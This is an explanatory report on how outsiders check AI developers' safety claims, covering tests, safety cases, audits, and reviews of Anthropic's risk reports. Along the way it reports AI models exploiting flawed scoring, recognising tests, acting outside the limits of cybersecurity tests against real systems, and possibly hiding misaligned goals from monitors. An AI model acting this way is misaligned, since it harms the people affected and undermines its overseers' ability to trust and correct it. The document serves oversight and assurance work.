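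If a model may have recognised that it was being tested, evaluators can run the test with and without cues about its purpose and publish both scores. Developers can also track the gap between test results and behaviour in real use, as OpenAI has started to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) pairs fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that try to make the model's alignment fail. But behaviour in real use is mostly evidence about ordinary situations, and many safety tests concern rare ones. An evaluator who can't tell whether the model's awareness changed the result should say so and give no conclusion, as an accountant does in a disclaimer of opinion.

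### Whether the test measures what the claim is about

Larch wants to argue from its model's score of 62 percent that the model can't give a beginner serious help in a laboratory. The score could be accurate and still be poor evidence for that claim. A simple first check is to compare it with people's scores on the same test. If experienced technicians average 60 percent, the model knows about as much as they do, and a threshold of 65 percent was probably too high. If they average 95 percent, Larch's argument is stronger, though a written test still leaves out most of what happens at a laboratory bench.

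A more direct test would give beginners a harmless laboratory task and let half of them use the model. This is closer to the claim but much less precise. Suppose 8 of 20 people succeed with the model and 5 of 20 without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 29 points either way, so the result is consistent with the model being no help or a large help. Larch would do better to report both kinds of test, since the other kind is more precise but answers an easier question.

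Honeypot results can make a model look more honest than it is. Across peralice's whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. But when peralice gave Fable an ordinary coding task with a flaw in its scoring, Fable exploited the flaw. peralice's impression was that Fable lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at avoiding obvious traps. That impression rests on very few tasks, but a developer that quoted only the 10 percent figure would give readers too favorable a view of Fable.

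### What a developer should publish with a score

Readers can't make most of these checks if the developer publishes only the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Its three lead authors built on an earlier checklist and revised the draft after comments from specialist reviewers. A reader can give a developer's report 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing for the rest.

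*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard with three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025, which were written before the standard existed. The comparison was meant to find changes that would noticeably help readers and to learn which recommendations developers would find hard to follow.

The grades measure disclosure, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test, though the description would at least let an expert see what is wrong with it. The total can also mislead, because a report that partly satisfies every criterion gets the same total as one that fully satisfies half of them and ignores the rest. The ignored half might include everything about elicitation, so it is better to read the individual grades.

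Outside evaluators need permission to disclose the limits of their work. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of the work. Readers should therefore be able to learn which versions Apollo tested and what it could not see.

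Finding out what happened after a bad result is also useful. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 findings. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86 percent, the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard. Of 211 adverse findings, 40 showed up in government policy and only one led to binding action.

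The 86 percent is probably higher than the share of findings that companies ignored. A fix counted as a response only if it was public and the company credited the finding, so a developer that quietly repaired the problem would count as not responding. But customers can't rely on a repair they don't know about. If Larch announces a repair, the bad result no longer applies to the model it sells, and somebody has to rerun the test on the new version.

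## Reviewing a safety case or a risk report

To justify releasing the model, Larch has to argue from its score of 62 percent, and from much other evidence, that the release is safe enough. A safety case is such an argument written down in a structured form. A risk report is usually less structured and may cover several models and dangers at once, but a reviewer can analyze it in the same way.

Safety cases are much older than modern AI. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Engineers also write them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft.

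### The parts of a safety case

| Part | What it is | Larch's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that could turn out to be false | Releasing the model won't give beginners serious help with a biological weapon |
| Argument | The reasons why the evidence supports the claim | The model knows too little to help, and filters would block dangerous answers anyway |
| Evidence | Test results, records and inspections | The score of 62 percent, a trial with beginners and a log of attacks on the filters |
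| Recorded doubts | Ways the argument could fail, and what the author did about each | The model may have recognized the test, so Larch reran it without the cues |

Most claims break down into smaller ones, so a full safety case looks like a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. At each branch, the author should state whether the claim above needs all the smaller claims or just one of them. Larch's argument is unclear on this. The filters are a backup if the model has too little knowledge, but if it has nearly enough, the release is safe only if the filters work.

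Engineers often call the doubts recorded in a safety case "defeaters". If a safety case lists none, the author probably didn't look for them or decided not to write them down, so their absence doesn't make the case stronger.

### Testing the steps, the evidence and the list of threats

To test a step in the argument, the reviewer assumes that all the evidence is true and asks whether the claim could still be false. Even if Larch's filters stop 99 percent of attacks, they can't stop a thief who has copied the weights, so the argument needs another claim about how well Larch guards the weights. A reviewer who can read the whole argument can find a gap like this without special access.

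Testing the evidence requires access. The reviewer traces each number back to a log and checks which model it describes. She also looks for evidence that the developer left out, possibly by accident. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company noticed in August, while collecting material for METR, that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

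A reviewer who checked the three original incidents would have found them accurately described, but the list would still have been incomplete. Encouragingly, Anthropic found the fourth incident just by preparing evidence for an outsider.

Direct questions can also lead a developer to revise its report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look better than it was. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but spoke to only one before publishing. That employee's account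 was broadly consistent with the answers.

Reviewers can't easily find some gaps by asking the company, because nobody there knows about them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes filters that failed to run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report during that period. Only someone who tested the filters on that traffic would have found the problem.

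A reviewer looking for missing threats should write her own list before reading the developer's, since it is hard to think of new dangers after seeing someone else's list. She can also compare the developer's list with earlier versions. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report covered nine pathways to catastrophe, while its 2026 reports cover eight, leaving out leaks that sabotage the developer itself. Anthropic may have had a good reason for dropping that pathway, but a reviewer should ask what it was.

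### What five good claims add up to

Suppose Larch's conclusion depends on five claims all being true, and a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

The claims in a safety case are rarely independent, but there are limits on how much this can change the result:

- **At worst, 75 percent.** The claims never fail together, so the five separate 5 percent chances add up to 25 percent.
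- **At best, 95 percent.** The claims always fail together, so there is only one 5 percent chance of failure.

A reviewer who is 95 percent sure of each of five claims may be only 75 percent sure of a conclusion that depends on all of them. If the claims are independent, she needs about 99 percent confidence in each to be 95 percent sure of the conclusion. With eight claims at 95 percent, her confidence in the conclusion is 66 percent if the claims are independent, and between 60 and 95 percent otherwise.

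A backup argument, one that would be enough if the main argument failed, can strengthen a safety case. If the two arguments are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96 percent. If any mistake that ruins one would also ruin the other, the chance is still 80 percent. A developer can easily count one piece of evidence twice by using it in two arguments that look separate.

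The risk of catastrophe from a false claim depends on both the chance that the claim is false and the chance that a false claim would lead to catastrophe. If the first is 23 percent and the second is one in a hundred, this adds about 0.23 percentage points to the risk. Many people would consider that unacceptable for a catastrophe.

The percentages are usually judgments, and safety cases often use words like "unlikely" instead. The arithmetic is still useful for spotting a conclusion that sounds more certain than the claims behind it. It also helps the reviewer decide which claims to focus on, because raising confidence in one claim from 80 to 95 percent strengthens the conclusion far more than raising it in another from 95 to 99.

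### The eight claims in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's risk report, published on August 14, 2026, covers the period up to July 15. Its misalignment section deals with two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The Next Web reported that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

Anthropic distinguishes known from unknown misalignment. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, or "context-dependent" if it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. It is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight listed pathways, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company.

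The claims below closely follow the wording in Anthropic's report. The last two columns give a judgment of what an outsider with good access could establish.

| Claim | What an outsider could check | What is left to judgment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Logs and reruns of tests that ask models to act covertly | Whether the tests drew out the models' best performance | Partly verifiable |
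| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Incident records, transcripts and whether the list is complete | Whether similar incidents could lead to a catastrophe | Mostly verifiable |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | How Anthropic trained and tested the models | Whether its methods would have found the problem | Mostly judgment |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Which situations Anthropic tested | How models behave in the situations it didn't test | Mostly judgment |
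| 5. Harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | How much use the monitoring covers and how many planted cases it catches | Whether a real case would resemble the planted ones | Partly verifiable |
| 6. Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Very little, because the claim assumes that earlier checks failed | Nearly everything | Judgment |
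| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | Whether a particular threat is missing | Whether the list is complete | Judgment |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Who can change the training data and code | How skilled and motivated an attacker would be | Partly verifiable |

For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic combines these claims by multiplying the chance that it exists, the harm it would do and the share of that harm that nobody would prevent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity and doubts it is useful when nobody can measure the quantities. But it helps a reviewer see how much depends on each claim.

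Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 because if Anthropic had failed to notice pervasive misalignment, it would probably not have done much to limit the harm either. If Anthropic expected to prevent 60 percent of the harm but would actually prevent none, the harm from this kind of misalignment would be 2.5 times as large as Anthropic thought. This underestimate matters much less if Claim 3 is true and such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

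Claim 1 matters far more because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. Having seen no signs of hidden misalignment would then offer little reassurance, and monitoring would be less reliable, so two protections that seemed to back each other up would fail together. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, although he doubts some of the evidence for it.

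Claim 3 rests on four supporting claims, about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of these particular models, and the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic describes the problem as "unlikely" based on two of these and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, yet concludes that it is "very unlikely". This can be valid. Suppose experience with earlier models leaves a 10 percent chance of pervasive misalignment, and the assessment would catch it 80 percent of the time. A clean assessment then lowers the chance to about 2 percent. But if the assessment would miss any misalignment that earlier experience also missed, the chance stays at 10 percent. A reviewer therefore has to find out how far the four supporting claims depend on the same assumptions. Mowshowitz finds the claims about the bad-training experiments and the training of these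 models hard for an outsider to evaluate at all.

Claim 2 is the easiest to check, but Anthropic published it before assessing an important incident. On August 4, ten days before the risk report came out, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had acted outside the limits of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on October 23, ten weeks after the risk report. The nine runs didn't cause a catastrophe, so they don't disprove a claim about catastrophic harm, but a reviewer should have treated Claim 2 as provisional until somebody had studied them.

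The critics disagree most about claim 7. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report with the same eight pathways, METR agreed that low risk on each of them would mean low sabotage risk overall. Mowshowitz disagrees about the August report, arguing that a company's success in preparing for eight dangers it thought of is weak evidence about a danger it didn't expect. He also objects that Anthropic's definition leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy work by AI systems, which can also do serious damage.

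Mowshowitz has the better argument. The eight pathways are a sensible list, and ruling them out is very valuable. But whether the company would withstand a ninth pathway depends on its general precautions, such as how quickly staff notice that something is wrong. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic discovered its models' unintended internet access only in a later review, prompted by other companies' problems.

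Anthropic also records four doubts of its own. Besides the two about covert action and recognizing tests, it warns that its models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as the models grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Recorded doubts are useful only if they can change the conclusion. These appear to have had some effect, since Anthropic concluded that its claims supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" because of the uncertainty. Mowshowitz complains that elsewhere the company concedes a version of his objection and then proceeds as before.

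A reviewer with no access can still check that the overall risk is rated no lower than any of its parts. If the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", for example, the overall risk can't be "very low". Anthropic's final rating passes this check, but "very low" would have failed it.

### The Nimrod and the case for safety cases

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed only the year before.

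Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the British government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (October 2009) that escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot air duct. The safety case should have exposed this danger, which it listed as a numbered hazard. But BAE Systems, the company that did most of the work, had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including the one involving the duct. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. The Ministry of Defence's team later rated the fire risk as tolerable, on a basis that Haddon-Cave found plainly inadequate.

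There was also an independent adviser, QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to read BAE Systems' reports or otherwise check the work.

The Nimrod Review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the conclusion had no reason to look hard for evidence against it, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

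In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned that people writing a safety case will tend to look for evidence that the system is safe, because that is what they have to argue. She would rather have engineers look for ways it could be unsafe.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was simply a bad one. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter, clearer and written by people who knew the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on the dangers. Tim Kelly of the University of York had already described similar failures in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), including cases written to excuse a finished design. He treated these as misuses the profession could correct.

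The defenders are right that the document contained the warning. Anyone who had counted the open hazards would have seen that the work was unfinished, and a looser report might not have listed them. But the warning helps only if somebody reads the document looking for faults, and at least three organizations failed to do so. A developer that publishes a safety case without paying anyone to attack it has not finished the job. Developers can also easily combine Leveson's advice with the method by having a separate team write the strongest argument that the system is unsafe.

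### Where METR agreed with Anthropic but not with its reasons

METR reviewed five of Anthropic's reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026, and agreed with the main conclusion about catastrophic risk each time.

| Review | Access | Publication rights | Redactions to METR's text | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and calls with staff | Anthropic checked the text for confidential information | None | Agreed that risk was very low, with three significant issues |
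| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic could redact or veto | One minor point reworded | Agreed that risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak |
| Automated research and development, May 2026 | Additional non-public material | – | – | Agreed that risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |
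| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the August risk report only | Anthropic could redact or veto | None | Agreed, as a best guess, that risk was low, but not for Anthropic's reasons |
| Automated research and development, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Yes, with a description of all that mattered | Agreed that risk was low, but found that models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

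(METR describes how it carried out the May review in an appendix, not in its summary.)

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's four key claims about Opus 4.6 separately. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of them. It was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, but acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

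That is a weaker version of the reasoning about the Nimrod. Weeks of heavy public use are good evidence that a model lacks some dramatic new ability, because somebody would probably have noticed it, but they are poor evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Anthropic also could not have offered this evidence before the release.

The Opus 4.6 risk report also shows why a reviewer has to check the evidence behind a summary. Anthropic reported that none of 16 staff members thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. According to METR, three of the 16 had originally answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, but METR found that the risk report's wording overstated the result and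 worried that the follow-up might have pressured the five. Even an undisputed zero out of 16 would be weak evidence. The survey collected opinions and did not test the model, and even if the 16 were a random sample, up to about 17 percent of all staff could still hold the opposite view.

METR was harsher about Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the February risk report did not adequately support this, partly because Anthropic relied on another small survey, or the same one, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a whole field, suggested that the model was not capable enough. Based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic then revised the report,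 but the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still found the support inadequate.

An auditor of a large American company can give a clean opinion on the accounts and an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls. The auditor is then telling readers that the figures are right but that the company's own system can't be relied on to produce them. Similarly, METR's May review supports Anthropic's conclusion about one model but gives readers little reason to trust the next risk assessment Anthropic produces by the same process.

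An assessor's reason for agreeing with a report's conclusion also affects how long the agreement lasts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. If an assessor agrees because safeguards work, the conclusion may carry over to a stronger model with the same safeguards, but if she agrees because the model is too weak to do much harm, it may not hold for the next release.

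The same review shows how much can depend on private evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they worked from the report alone.

Reviews can also improve the document they examine. METR's first version of the pilot review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, although some of those were new. When Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report, METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues. However, a reader who sees only the final versions may overestimate the company's first attempt. For both 2026 reports that Anthropic revised, METR published a review of each version and recommended that readers start with the original. A reviewer who suggests many changes may also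 become less willing to criticize the result. Accountants' ethics rules treat this as a threat to objectivity.

### When the assessor makes her own argument

An outsider can also collect evidence and build her own argument instead of testing the company's. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without the company's permission. METR organized its findings around means, motive and opportunity: what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would get the chance.

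METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. A report on four companies also lets METR notice a danger that one of them has planned for and another has overlooked, which is hard to do when reviewing one company's safety case.

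Cotra argues that outside investigators should generally work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and finding creative ways to test them, and focus less on proving or disproving the claims in a safety case. In her view, no company has yet made public claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. An outsider who checks only the company's claims may therefore miss some of those questions. Reviewing a safety case still works well alongside this kind of investigation, because the case commits the developer to particular reasons, which makes it much harder to change the argument quietly when one of them fails.

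METR used both at Anthropic that autumn. Alongside its November review of the risk report, it published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

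The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

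From those figures alone, a sceptical reader could still believe that progress had barely accelerated. METR had also seen data on training, computing power and unreleased models. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's redactions removed most of METR's best evidence, along with an analysis of what might slow progress down. Mowshowitz takes METR to be hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. He may be right, but the public can't check. By contrast, Cotra wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of METR's earlier report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face would be "about as good as mine".

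The redactions matter because Anthropic's models were close to a threshold. In the public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double the earlier pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

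The public sentence may well have been true, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold. Only someone with the private version could see how small the margin was. A reviewer with access to both versions should compare them sentence by sentence. METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold by July 15, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra went further in her own reading of METR's assessment, concluding that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

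## Checking a developer's practices and controls

METR could give only a rough estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It is usually much easier to check what a developer's staff did. If Larch, the imaginary AI developer, claims it ran the required tests before every release last year, an auditor can compare the dated test logs with the record of release dates.

Claims that a developer followed its written policy suit ordinary assurance better than most claims about AI. They concern past events, and the policy supplies the criteria by specifying the tests, the person who approves a release and the deadline. Two competent auditors with the same records should reach the same answer without having to know whether the model is dangerous.

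These claims can still matter a great deal. The New York Times reported in September that, months before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the newspaper saw company emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. An auditor comparing the test schedule with the security checklist might have found the missing checks in time.

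### Design first, then operation

A control is a procedure that prevents or catches a particular failure. Larch's main control is a release gate. Nobody may release a model until the head of safety has signed a form confirming that the required tests are complete.

The auditor starts with the gate's design, meaning whether it would work if everyone followed it. She goes through one release step by step with the people involved to find out whether the deployment software blocks unsigned releases or Larch relies on engineers to remember the rule. She also checks whether the head of safety sees the test results or only a ticked box, who can override the gate, and whether the policy covers models that Larch's staff use before the public does. If an engineer can release a model without anyone noticing, the gate is badly designed, even if there are many signed forms.

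Then she tests operation, meaning whether the gate worked throughout a period. Accountants make the same division in SOC 2 reports. SOC 2 is an AICPA examination of the controls over a company's information systems, and it comes in two types:

- **Type 1** gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date.
- **Type 2** also gives an opinion on whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

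Both types give reasonable assurance, but a Type 1 report, like a report on reserves at one date, doesn't cover what happens on other dates. Larch could introduce its gate on Monday, get a good Type 1 report on Tuesday and ignore the gate from Wednesday.

### Twelve releases and one missing signature

Suppose Larch released 12 models and updates in 2026. The auditor needs a complete list, so she takes it from the deployment logs. The safety team's folder of signed forms would be a bad source, because a release that bypassed the gate would not be in it.

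Accountants often test only two to five instances of a control that operates about once a month. The table gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one unsigned release.

| Releases sampled | If 1 of the 12 is unsigned | If 3 are unsigned | If 5 are unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 45% | 68% |
| 4 | 33% | 75% | 93% |
| 6 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A clean sample of four releases is weak evidence that every release was signed. If one release were unsigned, the auditor's sample would still miss it two times out of three.

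Now suppose she samples four releases and finds that one is unsigned. She can't report that a quarter of Larch's releases lacked a signature, because the number of unsigned releases for the year could be anything from one to nine. Since only eight releases are left, she should check them all. If all eight are signed, she can report that 11 of the 12 releases were signed, with no sampling error.

What she may conclude depends on how Larch worded its claim:

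- "The head of safety signed off every release" is false. One exception is enough, even though Larch managed 92 percent.
- "We ran the required tests before every release" may still be true. A missing signature is not a missing test, so she has to check the test logs for that release.
- "Our release gate operated effectively" depends on why the signature is missing.

If the head of safety approved the release by email the night before and nobody filed the form, Larch has a record-keeping problem. If an engineer used an emergency override to release Larch's most capable model, the gate failed on the release where it mattered most, and 11 signatures on smaller updates don't make up for that. A form signed a week after the launch should count as missing, because by then it could no longer stop the release.

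In a Type 2 report, the auditor would list the missing signature as an exception. She could still give an unqualified opinion if another control served the same purpose, such as software that blocks the deployment of any model without a full set of test results. Without such a control, she would probably have to qualify her opinion.

Twelve signatures would not show that the tests were any good, or that Larch will use the gate in 2027. They might not even show that the head of safety thought about each decision, since signing every form within two minutes leaves the same record as reading every result first. The auditor can look for releases that the head of safety delayed, questioned or refused, and should ask why if she finds none in a year of 12 releases.

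### What SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certify

Developers and companies that sell AI products often advertise one or more of three schemes.

| Scheme | What the outsider checks | What the company gets | What it leaves out about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | An accountant's opinion with reasonable assurance | Whether it has dangerous abilities or behaves as intended |
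| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits | A certificate from a certification body | How any particular model behaves |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attack and prevention of errors | A certificate, with technical tests every quarter | Hidden aims, and behaviour outside the product tested |

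SOC 2 comes closest to the release gate example. The AICPA's criteria already call for a company to test and approve changes to its software, so an accountant could include Larch's gate in a SOC 2 examination. But the company chooses its own objectives and controls, and the criteria do not list dangerous abilities to test for, so a gate that required only a speed test could pass.

The scope can also be narrow. A company may limit its SOC 2 report to one product and exclude its suppliers' controls. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that runs on Larch's model. The chatbot company could have an excellent SOC 2 report that covers nothing Larch does.

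SOC 2 reports also vary in how much testing is behind them. A buyer should read the list of tests in a Type 2 report as well as the opinion. It is a bad sign if the accountant mostly "inspected the policy" or "inquired of management", gives no sample sizes, or describes tests that could apply to any company. The PCAOB doesn't inspect these reports. The AICPA relies on peer review, in which another accounting firm looks at a selection of the accountant's work about every three years.

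The SOC 2 criteria may soon change, because the AICPA has proposed an update to them (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, October 2026). The comment period runs until January 15, 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. To get a certificate, Larch would have to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, put people in charge of them, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. Certifiers can also be accredited. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* describes how Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sought accreditation as part of its plan to help clients with AI governance.

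A certificate is useful evidence that a company has an organized way of dealing with risks, but the risks may still be serious, because a company can identify a serious risk, record it properly and decide to accept it. The certificate also does not use the accountants' levels of limited and reasonable assurance.

AIUC-1 provides more evidence about behaviour than the other two, because testers try to make the product fail. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance, and applies to AI agents, software that takes actions as well as answering questions. An insurer that pays for failures has good reason to want a demanding test, but it may also sell more policies if more companies pass.

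Fieldguide sells AI agents to accounting firms. Schellman certified the agents against the AIUC-1 standard, which supports the claim that they met the standard's requirements when Schellman assessed them. It does not support Fieldguide's (2026) broader claim that the certification "validates" that the agents operate safely in high-stakes work.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The combination makes sense because an accountant can check whether the company follows its procedures, and technical testers can check whether the agent resists attacks. However, the review is limited to business risk. A customer worried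 about leaked records or unauthorized refunds would learn a lot from the two reports, but a government worried about biological weapons would learn very little.

The joint offering includes quarterly retesting, which is much better than testing once a year. But if Larch updated the model behind an agent every three weeks, about four versions would go live between tests. A buyer should find out whether an update triggers a new test.

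Accounting firms also offer their own services, such as the formal independent assurance over AI controls that PwC UK (2025) launched. PwC distinguished this from its existing advisory work, which includes testing and validating AI tools, so a buyer who sees PwC's name on a document needs to know which service produced it.

### What the White House accord asks for

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

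1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

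Large companies organize their financial controls in much the same way. The third layer covers whether controls are working, which an accountant assesses in a Type 2 report. But the accord doesn't specify a level of assurance, so a company could arguably keep its promise by hiring either an accounting firm for a full examination or an evaluator for a short list of agreed checks.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from tighter rules, but she is right that two developers could meet the same commitment with very different amounts of rigour.

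In December the six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
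| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor will presumably use. An accountant working under ISAE 3000 would want to see suitable criteria before accepting the job. A month's gap is manageable, and an auditor can help by telling a company if its draft standards are too vague to test. But she shouldn't write them herself, because she would then be judging her own work.

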